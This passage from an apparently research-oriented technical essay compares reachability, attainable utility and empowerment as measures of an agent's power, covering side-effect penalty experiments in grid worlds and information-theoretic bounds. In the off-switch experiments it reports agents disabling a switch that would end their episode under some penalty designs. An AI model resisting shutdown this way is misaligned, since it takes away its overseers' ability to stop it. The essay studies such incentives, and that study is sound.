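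An appendix to the 2018 paper contains a partial remedy, in which the agent earns a reward of e^(−δ) in each state, where δ is the distance between that state and the target. The reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.37 at distance 1, and 0 at infinite distance. If the two states with a single intact vase are at distance 0 from each other and all other distances are infinite, the penalty is ¼ for breaking the first vase and ½ for breaking the second, which matches the owner's ordering. But someone now has to choose the distances, and to do that they must judge which differences matter.

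Other goals concern the route as well as the destination. Suppose a hall leads to a cellar and a garden in each of two houses, but only one house has a passage from the cellar to the garden. Both rooms are one step from the hall in either house, so they are equally reachable from it. But the agent can fetch a bottle from the cellar and take it to the garden only in the house with the passage. Ordinary rewards on states can't express this goal either, unless the state description includes what the agent is carrying. Rewards can, however, penalize a route. Krakovna and colleagues point out that their measure stays the same if the only step to a target incurs a large negative reward.

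Indicator goals do have the advantage of a common scale. Multiplying all the rewards of one goal by 1,000 doesn't change how an agent would pursue it, but lets that goal dominate an average of attainable utilities. The attainable utility of an indicator goal is a probability of success, which can't exceed 1. Heitzig and Potham make this point about their own measure, which is also based on how attainable goals are and so avoids "utility monsters" whose utilities outweigh everyone else's.

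### The two penalties in grid worlds

The experiments on side effects compared reachability and attainable utility directly, although as penalties and not as measures of power. Krakovna and colleagues write both penalties in one form:

penalty = sum over goals of weight × f(value at baseline − value now)

Relative reachability uses indicator goals and a truncated difference, which sets gains to 0. The attainable utility penalty uses arbitrary reward functions and an absolute difference. The type of difference can be chosen separately from the goals, so Krakovna and colleagues could test each set of goals with each type of difference.

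They also varied the baseline. It was either the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted (the inaction baseline), or the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action (the stepwise baseline). The agents learned by trial and error in four small grid worlds:

- **Box:** The shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Agents with either penalty took the longer path under every baseline.
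- **Sushi:** A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. With the other two baselines they left it alone.
- **Vase:** The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. With the inaction baseline, under which the vase breaks, absolute differences led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Undiscounted relative reachability with truncated differences avoided this, because taking the vase off was reversible and cost nothing. The stepwise baseline prevented it in every version.
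- **Off-switch:** The agent can disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under truncated differences and left it alone under absolute ones, whether the goals were indicator goals or arbitrary rewards.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five grid worlds. Options corresponds to the box, Correction to the off-switch, and Offset to the vase on the belt. In Damage, the agent could bump into a pacing person, and in Interference, it could block a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which versions produced the best behavior.

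| Penalty | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, absolute, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same with truncated differences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same with the inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, truncated, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, and the attainable utility penalty failed each of those when it had the corresponding feature. Turner and colleagues therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used absolute differences and a stepwise baseline. The results support those two choices but give little reason to prefer random reward functions to indicator goals.

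The practical case for attainable utility rests more on the smaller amount of computation it requires. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which is 100 million values in a world of 10,000 states. With thirty auxiliary goals, attainable utility requires one value per goal for each state, or 300,000 in the same world.

Absolute differences also have drawbacks. Krakovna and colleagues warn that they can discourage an agent from making desirable changes. Naiff and Goel report that an agent could get around a penalty on its own gains by building a second agent and giving it the new abilities. This wouldn't avoid a penalty on losses, since the first agent would still have lost its abilities.

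### Later tests

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows how much the number of indicator goals matters. One of its comparison agents earned an extra reward for being able to return to its starting state, which amounts to a single indicator goal. In the box world, this agent pushed the box into the corner because it couldn't return to its starting state whichever way it pushed. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, it got both boxes stuck. An agent whose extra reward covered all possible target states, filtered through a baseline, caused no side effects in either world.

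In deterministic environments, that filtered reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. If the agent is n steps from a target and would be n′ steps away at the baseline, the reward for that target is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The relative reachability penalty is γⁿ′ minus this reward, and the agent can't change γⁿ′, so maximizing the reward minimizes the penalty.

The exact calculation ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent still left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

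*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) reuses the Options and Damage worlds in a test that scores the agent by attainable utility. The designers correct the agent at step 10. Its score is the reward it has collected by then for the true goal, plus its discounted attainable utility for that goal from the state it has reached. This score is averaged over goals the agent did not see in advance.

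Later work has moved further from reachability. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the attainable utility penalty also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules, without reducing performance on the main task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline action but replaces the values with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

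## Is empowerment attainable utility under some hidden distribution of goals?

For any single state, one can construct goals for which the state's attainable utility equals its empowerment. But these goals have to be tailored to the state, and no fixed goal distribution ranks all states the way empowerment does.

### Goals that make an action recognisable

Mutual information works in both directions, so it is also how much the result reveals about the action. Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, use the second reading:

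Empowerment(s) = max over π and q of E[log₂(q(a | s′) / π(a))]

Here the agent in state s picks action a with probability π(a). An onlooker who knows π but sees only the result s′ assigns action a the probability q(a | s′). For any π, the best q comes from Bayes' rule, which combines π with the transition probabilities from s.

The logarithm can be read as the reward of an agent whose goal is to make action a recognisable. In outcome s′, the agent receives log₂(q(a | s′) / π(a)), which is positive if the outcome raises the onlooker's probability for a and negative if it lowers it. In the hall with four dependable doors, the onlooker's probability for the chosen door rises from ¼ to 1, so the agent receives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is the hall's empowerment.

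This also works when outcomes are noisy. In the hall whose two doors lead to the wrong room one time in ten, the goal for the left door gives a reward of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits in the left room and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits in the right one. An agent that takes the left door gets an average reward of 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which again equals the hall's empowerment.

For this to be attainable utility, action a must also be the best way to pursue its own goal. Proving that requires a distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

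D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s′) log₂(P(s′)/Q(s′))

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Let Pₐ be the distribution of outcomes after action a, and let M be the average of these distributions under the best π. By Bayes' rule the goal for action a pays log₂(Pₐ(s′)/M(s′)), so an agent that pursues this goal by taking some action b earns on average

D(P_b‖M) − D(P_b‖Pₐ)

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows that all the options the best π uses are equally far from M and that no other option is further away. That distance is the empowerment, so the first term can't exceed it. The second term can only reduce the total, and it is zero when b is a. The agent therefore does best by taking action a, and its attainable utility for every such goal equals the empowerment of the state.

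The problem is that the goals change with the state being scored, because both π and q depend on that state's transition probabilities. The same room can therefore be worth different amounts to agents that start in different halls. Any other choice of π and q also defines a set of goals, but the average attainable utility for those goals never exceeds the state's empowerment. Empowerment is thus the average attainable utility when each state is scored with the goals of this kind that give it the highest average.

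A simpler way to turn empowerment into a reward is to give the agent a reward equal to each state's empowerment when it reaches that state. Leibfried and colleagues propose adding such a bonus to an agent's ordinary reward. This gives the agent a reason to visit states with high empowerment, but it doesn't explain a state's empowerment as an ability to achieve goals.

### Theorems that connect empowerment to reward

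Fixing the goals in advance gives ordinary attainable utility. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent learns to reach whichever target it is given. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) treats this kind of learning as a case of empowerment. To see the connection, suppose the target g comes from a fixed distribution, and the onlooker's guess q(g | s′) is always a bell curve of constant width centred on s′, the state where the agent ends up. Then log q(g | s′) is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between s′ and g, so the agent's reward is higher the closer it gets to the target.

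For these fixed goals, the average attainable utility plus the entropy of the target is a lower bound on the information that the agent's final position can carry about the target. That information can't exceed empowerment. The bound becomes exact only if the targets and the onlooker's rule can adapt to the state, which means the goals are no longer fixed.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove an exact equality, but it equates empowerment with a loss. In their setup, an agent chooses a starting distribution over states before it learns its reward function. An adversary then picks the reward function, and the agent may move to another feasible distribution. Its loss is the reward it still misses plus the divergence D between the new distribution and the old one. The best starting distribution is the average over the policies that maximise mutual information, and the worst-case loss from it equals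 the maximum mutual information.

In the four-door hall, the best preparation is to be equally likely to enter each room. If the adversary then offers an enormous reward in one room, the agent has to switch to entering that room with certainty, for a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With eight doors the loss would be 3 bits. A more empowered agent has a larger loss here because its options are further apart, so the theorem doesn't show that empowered agents earn more. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on states and that the agent adapts in a single exact step in the space of state distributions, without having to collect data. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealised model of learning.

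They also show that the policies which maximise mutual information leave out many useful ones. Each policy in the set is optimal for some reward function. But under a mild regularity condition the set has at most as many distinct policies as there are states, while far more can be optimal across different reward functions. With ten states and four actions, the set has at most 10 of the 4¹⁰ possible policies, or about a million. For example, the fourth door beside the three unreliable ones is the best way to avoid the attic, but the best distribution for sending information never uses it.

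A third theorem does run from influence to reward. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, study an AI assistant that helps a person whose reward function it doesn't know. They define effective empowerment as the discounted sum, over time, of the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state. Unlike ordinary empowerment, this uses the person's actual behaviour, so it is 0 for someone who always takes the same door. Their bound is

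√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where e is 2.718… and the average runs over the reward functions the person might have. The number β describes how rational the person is: the higher it is, the more reliably they choose better actions over worse ones. For a given effective empowerment, the bound guarantees less reward when β is larger.

The proof requires that goals be drawn uniformly from all the ways of dividing a fixed total reward among the states, so one state can be worth more only if others are worth less. It also requires that every state be reachable under some pair of policies and that the discount rate be close enough to 1. The inequality sets a minimum reward for a given amount of influence but no maximum, so a person can earn a high reward with very little influence, for instance if the assistant brings them what they want.

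Myers and colleagues trained assistants to maximise effective empowerment in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and tested them with a simulated person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the person's rewards. The empowerment-trained assistant also scored highest in two other layouts, with 72 against 59 and 60 in one, and 8.4 against 6.0 and 6.0 in the other. These results support effective empowerment as a training objective in that game, but are weaker evidence about channel capacity, which the assistants didn't maximise.

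### Why no fixed distribution gives the same ranking

In one-step worlds without noise, equally weighted indicator goals give the same ranking as empowerment. With noise, no distribution of goals does. The fourth door excludes every regular distribution, because it left empowerment unchanged but raised average attainable utility under all of them. A different example excludes the remaining distributions.

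In state A, an agent has two reliable doors, one to room 1 and one to room 2. In state B, it has one door each for rooms 3, 4 and 5, but each door leads to the wrong room 12 per cent of the time, with the other two equally likely. Empowerment ranks A higher. It is 1 bit in A and 0.936 bits in B, which is log₂ 3 (1.585 bits) minus the 0.649 bits of uncertainty about the room that remain once the door is known.

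Now a guard stands in each hall. Half the time, the guard takes the agent to room 1, whichever door the agent chooses. A's empowerment falls to 0.322 bits and B's to 0.468 bits, so B now ranks higher.

Attainable utility can't change order in this way. With or without the guard, the best door for a given goal is the same. The guard only replaces half of the result with room 1, so for either state X and any goal R

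AU(X with guard; R) = ½ R(room 1) + ½ AU(X; R)

The first term is the same for A and B. The difference between their values is therefore exactly half of what it was, with the same sign, and this remains true after averaging over any goal distribution. A distribution that ranks A above B without the guard must also do so with the guard. Empowerment doesn't, so no fixed goal distribution can reproduce its ranking, and neither can any order-preserving rescaling of the average. (Decision theorists call the underlying principle the independence axiom.)

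The table gives two distributions as a check. The first uses independent uniform goals. The second uses indicator goals chosen to favor A, with probability ¼ for each of rooms 1 and 2 and ⅙ for each of the other three.

| Measure | A | B | A with guard | B with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.936 | 0.322 | 0.468 |
| Average attainable utility, independent uniform goals | 0.667 | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.603 |
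| Average attainable utility, goals that favor A | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.345 |

The first distribution puts B ahead in both cases and the second puts A ahead in both cases.

The guard reduces empowerment more in A because an onlooker who finds the agent in room 1 can't be sure whether the agent chose that room or the guard took it there. In B, the agent never gets to room 1 through its own doors, so the onlooker can tell when the guard has stepped in. The other half of the time, the onlooker learns as much about the agent's choice of door as before. The empowerment of B therefore halves exactly, while that of A falls by more than two thirds.

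The tailored goals change accordingly. In A without the guard, room 1 is worth 1 bit under the goal of making the first door recognisable. With the guard, the agent takes that door three times in five under the best π and ends up in room 1 four times in five, so being there is worth only log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits. In B, rooms 3, 4 and 5 are worth the same under the tailored goals as before, and room 1 is worth nothing. The reversal therefore happens because room 1 is worth less to the agent in A, although the room itself hasn't changed.

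The guard also reverses the order of A and B under capability-based power, but in the opposite direction, with B higher without the guard and A higher with it. With an exponent of 2 and one goal per room, the sum inside the logarithm is 2 for A and 2.32 for B without the guard, and 1.25 for A and 0.83 for B with it.

### An upper bound from summed reachability

Although the rankings can differ, attainable utility does limit how large or small empowerment can be. Heitzig and Potham prove an upper bound for one-step worlds in which each goal is a single outcome and the agent always takes the best action for its goal. If Z is summed reachability, then

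Empowerment ≤ log₂ Z

The proof uses a probability distribution, Q, obtained by dividing each outcome's highest available probability by Z. No action can give an outcome more than its highest available probability, so Pₐ(s′)/Q(s′) is at most Z, and D(Pₐ‖Q) is at most log₂ Z for every action. Mutual information is the average divergence of the actions' distributions from their mean. Replacing that mean with any other distribution, such as Q, can't make the average smaller. Mutual information is therefore at most log₂ Z for every π, and so is empowerment, which is its maximum over π.

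In research on information leaks, log₂ Z is called min-capacity or maximal leakage. It measures how much seeing the result helps an onlooker guess the agent's action. Suppose the agent chooses at random in the hall with two doors that go wrong one time in ten. An onlooker guesses correctly half the time without seeing the result and 90 per cent of the time after seeing it. That is 1.8 times as often, and 1.8 is the hall's summed reachability, so log₂ Z is 0.85 bits. Summed reachability and empowerment both depend on how well the result identifies the action, but summed reachability depends only on how often the onlooker guesses correctly, while empowerment also depends on how confident the onlooker can be.

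Empowerment and log₂ Z are equal in worlds without noise, and both are 0 when every action has the same distribution of results. Between these extremes, log₂ Z can be a very loose upper bound on empowerment. If the doors lead to the wrong room 45 per cent of the time, log₂ Z is 0.14 bits but empowerment is 0.007 bits.

Heitzig and Potham state the result as a comparison with their own measure, which equals log₂ Z when the exponent is 1. But their axioms require an exponent greater than 1, and then the inequality with ordinary empowerment can fail. With an exponent of 2, their measure for the doors that go wrong 45 per cent of the time is log₂(2 × 0.55²) = −0.72, which is below the empowerment. For exponents greater than 1, they prove an upper bound on a modified empowerment that subtracts a penalty for noise. They only conjecture a similar inequality for longer horizons. The bound also fails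 if the agent doesn't always choose well, because their measure depends on the agent's mistakes and channel capacity doesn't.

### A chain of lower bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues approach empowerment from below. A person has one of N equally likely goals and pursues it for a fixed number of steps, while an observer sees every state but not the goal. Their theorem is

attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

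Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the path of states that follows. Directed information measures how much the person's actual actions influence that path. Empowerment here is the closed-loop form, defined over whole paths.

The first inequality starts with a guess. If no path satisfies two goals, the observer can name whichever goal was satisfied and will be right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain when someone guesses with error rate ε. This gives

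attainment floor = log₂ N − h(ε) − ε log₂(N − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε, and 1 − ε is the average probability of attaining a goal. When the error rate is as high as that of a blind guess, the floor is 0. If a person attains each of two goals 90 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up in the same failed state, the floor is 0.53 bits. The actual goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because the observer learns the goal completely in nine cases out of ten and knows when the attempt has failed. Fano's inequality can't assume this and has to allow for misleading failures.

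The second inequality holds because the goal can influence the path only through the person's actions. If the actions were fixed in advance, this would follow from the rule that processing a message can't add information to it. But when the person reacts to events, their actions depend on earlier states as well as the goal. For example, suppose the states are noise and the person presses a button to report whether the first state matched the goal. Knowing whether the button was pressed then tells us how the goal and the path are related, even though the person didn't cause that relationship. Directed information avoids this problem because it counts only the influence of actions on later states.

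The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum directed information over all possible ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

A hall with four dependable doors shows how the quantities can differ. Two doors lead to rooms upstairs and two to rooms downstairs. A person in the hall wants to be either upstairs or downstairs and doesn't care which room they reach. They always succeed, so the attainment floor and goal revelation are both 1 bit. If they choose randomly between the two doors to their preferred floor, directed information is 2 bits, because the exact room also depends on their action. If they always use the same door for each floor, directed information is 1 bit, but empowerment is 2 bits in both cases.

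With N goals, goal revelation can't exceed log₂ N bits, however much the person can influence. It can be lower if different goals lead to the same behaviour, or if different behaviours lead to the same path. For example, if a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, the observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate these two effects exactly.

The attainment floor requires goals that never overlap, which can be ensured by counting only the first target a person reaches. For overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another lower bound on goal revelation. It compares how often people satisfy the goal they pursue with how often a path would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. If the average path satisfies half of all goals, the bound is 0.53 bits when people succeed 90 per cent of the time and 0 when they succeed half the time. Researchers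 can estimate both rates from records of what people wanted and what happened.

None of the inequalities can be reversed, and empowerment can be high even if every goal is out of reach.

Together with the upper bound, the chain confines empowerment to a range. In a one-step world where each of N outcomes is a goal and the agent always takes the best action, both bounds depend only on the average attainable utility u:

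log₂ N − h(1 − u) − (1 − u) log₂(N − 1) ≤ Empowerment ≤ log₂(N u)

The lower bound is again 0 if u is at most 1/N. For B without the guard, if we count only the three rooms the agent can reach, u is 0.88 and the lower bound is 0.936 bits, which is the exact empowerment. With the guard, empowerment is between 0.19 and 0.58 bits for A and between 0.14 and 0.86 bits for B. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which state has more empowerment.

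### Two ways to measure the same set

Empowerment and attainable utility both describe the size of the feasible set. Eysenbach and colleagues write that expected reward is the inner product of a distribution with the vector of rewards. Each goal therefore defines a direction, and its attainable utility is how far the feasible set extends in that direction. Average attainable utility is this extent averaged over the goal distribution.

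With independent uniform goals, an agent that has no choice gets ½ on average, and any excess over ½ comes from the size of the feasible set. The excess is 0.167 for A and 0.205 for B. The guard moves every available distribution halfway towards the corner that represents "certainly room 1", which shrinks the feasible set to a half-scale copy of itself. Both excesses therefore halve, to 0.083 and 0.103.

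Empowerment is the radius of the same set, as in the result by Ji and colleagues. The centre is the distribution that makes the distance to the furthest feasible distribution as small as possible, measured by the divergence D, and empowerment is that distance. An extra option can therefore extend the set in some direction without increasing the radius. For the three unreliable doors, the centre gives each room a probability of ⅓, and each door's distribution is 0.66 bits away from it. The fourth door's distribution is 0.58 bits away, so adding it does not increase the radius.

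Equal shifts in a distribution can also change divergence by different amounts, depending on where they start. When the error rate of two doors rises from 0 to 10 per cent, empowerment falls by 0.47 bits, but a rise from 40 to 50 per cent lowers it by only 0.03 bits. Summed reachability falls by 0.2 in both cases. This is why shrinking two feasible sets by the same proportion can reverse their order under empowerment but not under attainable utility.

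## How do noise and chance make the measures disagree?

Suppose a switch turns a light on in one position and off in the other, but does the opposite of what it should with probability e. At e = 0 the agent controls the light completely. At e = ½ the light comes on half the time whatever the agent does. Between these points the measures follow simple formulas:

Empowerment = 1 − h(e)

Summed reachability = 2(1 − e)

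Average attainable utility = ½ + (½ − e)/3

Here h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The last formula assumes independent uniform goals, so the better of two random rewards averages ⅔ and the worse averages ⅓. The agent gets the better one with probability 1 − e.

| Measure | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
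| Summed reachability | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Average attainable utility | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Possible reachability | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Certain reachability | 2 | 0 | 0 |

As with the dependable and unreliable doors, the better switch dominates, so no measure can rank it lower. The measures differ in how much each failure lowers the score and in what score they give an agent with no influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* requires a measure to track "steering, not luck" and to be exactly zero for a party whose choices make no difference. At e = 0.5, only empowerment and certain reachability meet that requirement. Subtracting the score of an agent with no choice (1 for summed reachability, ½ for attainable utility) would make those two measures zero as well.

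Attainable utility and summed reachability fall in a straight line as e rises, because the best position for a given goal is the same at every e below ½. Each extra percentage point of failure moves the same amount of probability from the better result to the worse one. Empowerment falls along a curve, as it did for the unreliable doors. A failure rate of 1 per cent reduces empowerment by 8 per cent but summed reachability by only 1 per cent. Lowering the failure rate from 50 per cent, where the switch is useless, to 49 per cent adds 0.0003 bits of empowerment. When the switch has little influence left, halving that influence divides empowerment by four.

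The curve arises because channel capacity describes repeated use, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Someone who sends messages by flipping the switch that fails 10 per cent of the time can send about 531 bits in a thousand flips, almost without error. The rest goes to the redundancy needed to find out which flips failed, and locating even rare errors takes a lot of redundancy. A person who needs the light on once can't benefit from redundancy across a thousand flips. They get what they want 90 per cent of the time, and it's hard to see why that should count as only about half of full control.

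Noise reduces empowerment more when failures are hard to detect. Suppose another switch never turns the light the wrong way but visibly blows a fuse 40 per cent of the time. Its empowerment is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits, more than the 0.531 bits of the switch that silently goes wrong 10 per cent of the time. But it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, and its summed reachability (1.6 against 1.8) and average attainable utility (0.600 against 0.633) are both lower. Neither switch dominates the other, since only one can blow the fuse.

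The curve also affects which gambles an agent takes. Suppose it can take a switch that fails 12 per cent of the time, or accept an even chance of a perfect switch or a useless one and then learn which it got. The gamble has an expected empowerment of 0.5 bits, compared with 0.47 for the first switch. An agent that maximises expected empowerment will therefore gamble, although this lowers its average success rate from 88 to 75 per cent. Expected attainable utility and expected summed reachability are both higher for the first switch.

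One of the two assumptions behind these figures is that failures are unrelated to the agent's goal. Suppose someone else controls one flip in five. If they choose at random, the light is wrong 10 per cent of the time and average attainable utility is 0.633. If they know the agent's goal and work against it, the light is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the average falls to 0.600. Oberman similarly considers the worst case for a person who partly follows an AI adviser, and defines the person's power as the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says.

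The other assumption is that the agent knows how the switch works. A switch that always does the opposite of its label has the full 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that knows about the fault loses nothing, but one that trusts the label never gets what it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure of how well results identify goals can detect this kind of mistake. The person who attains each of two goals 90 per cent of the time has a goal revelation of 0.9 bits. If the results of pursuing the two goals were swapped, goal revelation would still be 0.9 bits, but both success rates would be zero.

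### Two certain outcomes against eight uncertain ones

The measures can rank two states in opposite orders when one state offers a few reliable outcomes and the other offers many unreliable ones. In a world with eight rooms, for example, an agent in state X can enter either of two rooms for certain. In state Y, it can aim at any of the eight, but it reaches its target 30 per cent of the time and ends up in each of the other seven rooms 10 per cent of the time.

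Equivalently, in Y the agent gets the room it chooses 20 per cent of the time and otherwise lands in one of the eight rooms at random, so it reaches its chosen room with probability 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3.

The table compares the two states. Its last column shows how often the agent would have to reach the room it aims for in order for Y to match X, if the failures were still spread evenly over the other seven rooms.

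| Measure | X | Y | Success rate at which Y draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reachability | 2 | 8 | Y is ahead at any rate |
| Summed reachability | 2 | 2.4 | 25% |
| Average attainable utility, independent uniform goals | 0.667 | 0.578 | 50% |
| Capability-based power, exponent 2 | 1 | −0.47 | 50% |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.154 | 63% |
| Certain reachability | 2 | 0 | Y is ahead only at 100% |

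Y has so little empowerment because its results depend only slightly on its choices. If the eight aims are equally likely, knowing where the agent aimed reduces an onlooker's uncertainty about the room by only 0.154 bits, from 3 to 2.846. The effective number of successor states, as Jung and colleagues describe it, is 2^0.154, or about 1.1, for Y and 2 for X.

Summed reachability is 2.4, the sum of eight 30 per cent chances. Possible reachability doesn't depend on the size of the chances, so it would stay at 8 even if someone disconnected the controls in Y and left the outcome entirely to chance.

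Summed reachability ranks states in the same order as indicator goals, where an agent wants one particular room. The disagreement here is therefore between two goal distributions, indicator goals and graded preferences. With an indicator goal, the agent in X succeeds whenever its room is available, which is a quarter of the time. In Y it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, whichever room it wants, so Y ranks higher. With graded preferences, the agent in X always gets the better of two rooms, worth 0.667 on average. In Y, it gets its favorite room, worth 0.889 on average, only 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise it gets one of the other rooms, worth 0.444 on average, so Y averages 0.578 and X ranks higher.

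The many weak chances in Y give it a lead under indicator goals only when the agent would accept just one room. If either of two randomly chosen rooms would satisfy the agent, its chance of success is 46 per cent in X and 40 per cent in Y.

The last column shows how much reliability it takes, under each measure, to make up for having fewer outcomes. If the aim succeeds 40 per cent of the time, only summed and possible reachability rank Y above X. At 55 per cent, attainable utility under both goal distributions does too, but empowerment still ranks X higher. The result for capability-based power depends on its exponent, which Heitzig and Potham leave adjustable, though they require a preference for reliable outcomes. Raising the exponent from 2 to 3 moves the point at which Y draws level from 50 to 63 per cent, almost the same as for empowerment.

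In a larger world, maximising mutual information leads an agent to seek results that it can keep distinct. Gregor and his co-authors showed this in *Variational Intrinsic Control* on a grid where each step carried a 20 per cent risk of a push in a random direction. They had an agent train thirty policies and rewarded it when a second program could identify the policy it had followed from its final position. The policies learned to end in different parts of the grid. Noise like this makes it hard to tell which of two neighbouring cells a policy was aiming for, so the agent's effective options are patches of the grid rather than single cells.

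### A coin toss that the agent can see

In the examples so far, the agent can't respond to chance events, but often an agent sees what has happened and still has time to react. Whether a formula accounts for these reactions can matter more than how it values unreliable outcomes.

Suppose a coin toss decides which way a switch works. After heads, "up" turns the light on and "down" turns it off. After tails, the positions are reversed. The agent can see the coin before it touches the switch, but someone then puts the coin away, so the final state is only "on" or "off". The windy world with the swapped buttons had the same structure. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) also uses it, in a logic gate that lets a controller either flip an unknown bit or leave it alone.

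As in the windy world, open-loop empowerment over end states is 0 bits, but an agent that looks first can get either result with certainty. Its certain reachability is 2 and its average attainable utility is 0.667, the same as with a perfect switch. This gap arises because the usual formula for empowerment is open-loop and the other two measures are closed-loop, and it has nothing to do with the value of unreliable outcomes. For a blind agent, summed reachability would be 1 and average attainable utility ½, the same as for the useless switch.

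If the coin stays on the table, an onlooker who sees both the coin and the light can work out which position the agent chose. Open-loop empowerment is then 1 bit, even for an agent that never looks at the coin and gets the light it wants only half the time. Removing the coin leaves no record of the toss in the final state, which reduces this agent's empowerment to zero without changing its ability to get the light it wants.

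Klyubin and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. In a footnote to their original definition, they note that knowing the state of a channel may increase its capacity. They suggest adding a "context" variable to empowerment, which in the example would be the coin, but leave it out for simplicity.

Touchette and Lloyd measure control by how much it reduces the entropy of the final state. They prove that a controller that observes the system can outperform a blind one by at most the number of bits it observes, a result they had stated in an earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Without looking, an agent that wants the light on has 1 bit of uncertainty about the light. Seeing the coin provides 1 bit, which is just enough to remove that uncertainty.

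If the agent misreads the coin one time in ten, looking gives it only 0.531 bits of information. It then gets the wrong light one time in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. This makes the coin-operated switch equivalent to the switch that fails 10 per cent of the time. Whether a failure counts as chance or as poor eyesight depends on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment.

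The disadvantage of acting without looking grows over many steps. *Variational Intrinsic Control* compared open-loop and closed-loop empowerment in a grid world that contains a square laid out like a chessboard. On cells of one color, the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other color only up or down. A wrong move sends it to a far corner, where it stays for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail to happen, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which color it is on. Each step works like the coin and the switch, and the longer the sequence, the more likely this agent is to end up in the corner. An agent guided by open-loop empowerment therefore prefers to stay in a narrow corridor beside the square, while an agent that can look can cross the square without risk.

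### Versions of empowerment for an agent that looks

Letting the actions depend on the coin is not enough if the formula stays the same. Suppose an agent looks at the coin, then chooses to turn the light on half the time and off half the time. "Up" then goes with "on" exactly as often as with "off", so the mutual information between the switch position and the light is 0, even though the agent has complete control. The switch position predicts the light only if you know how the coin fell.

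*Variational Intrinsic Control* avoids the problem by treating a whole policy as the input. The agent chooses between "turn the light on" and "turn the light off", then looks at the coin to carry out the policy it chose. The choice of policy fully determines the light, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

Capdepuy's version uses directed information, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) writes out with one term for each observation:

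I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | O₁, …, Oₙ₋₁)

In the example, the first observation is the coin, which the agent can't influence, so the first term is 0. The second is the light, which reveals the switch position when the coin is known, so the second term is 1 bit.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define a third version. Process empowerment is the largest mutual information between the final state and everything that led up to it:

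Process empowerment(s₀) = max over policies of I(S_T+1; S₁, …, S_T, A₀, …, A_T)

The policies can react to all earlier states and actions. The coin and the switch position together determine the light, so process empowerment is again 1 bit. In a world without noise, the actions determine every intermediate state, so including those states adds nothing and process empowerment equals the open-loop figure.

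Tiomkin and his co-authors calculate closed-loop empowerment with an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Open-loop empowerment uses one probability distribution over action sequences, while the closed-loop version uses a separate policy for each time step. The algorithm repeatedly updates each policy according to how much control it leaves over the future and how well the path so far predicts the final state, until the values settle.

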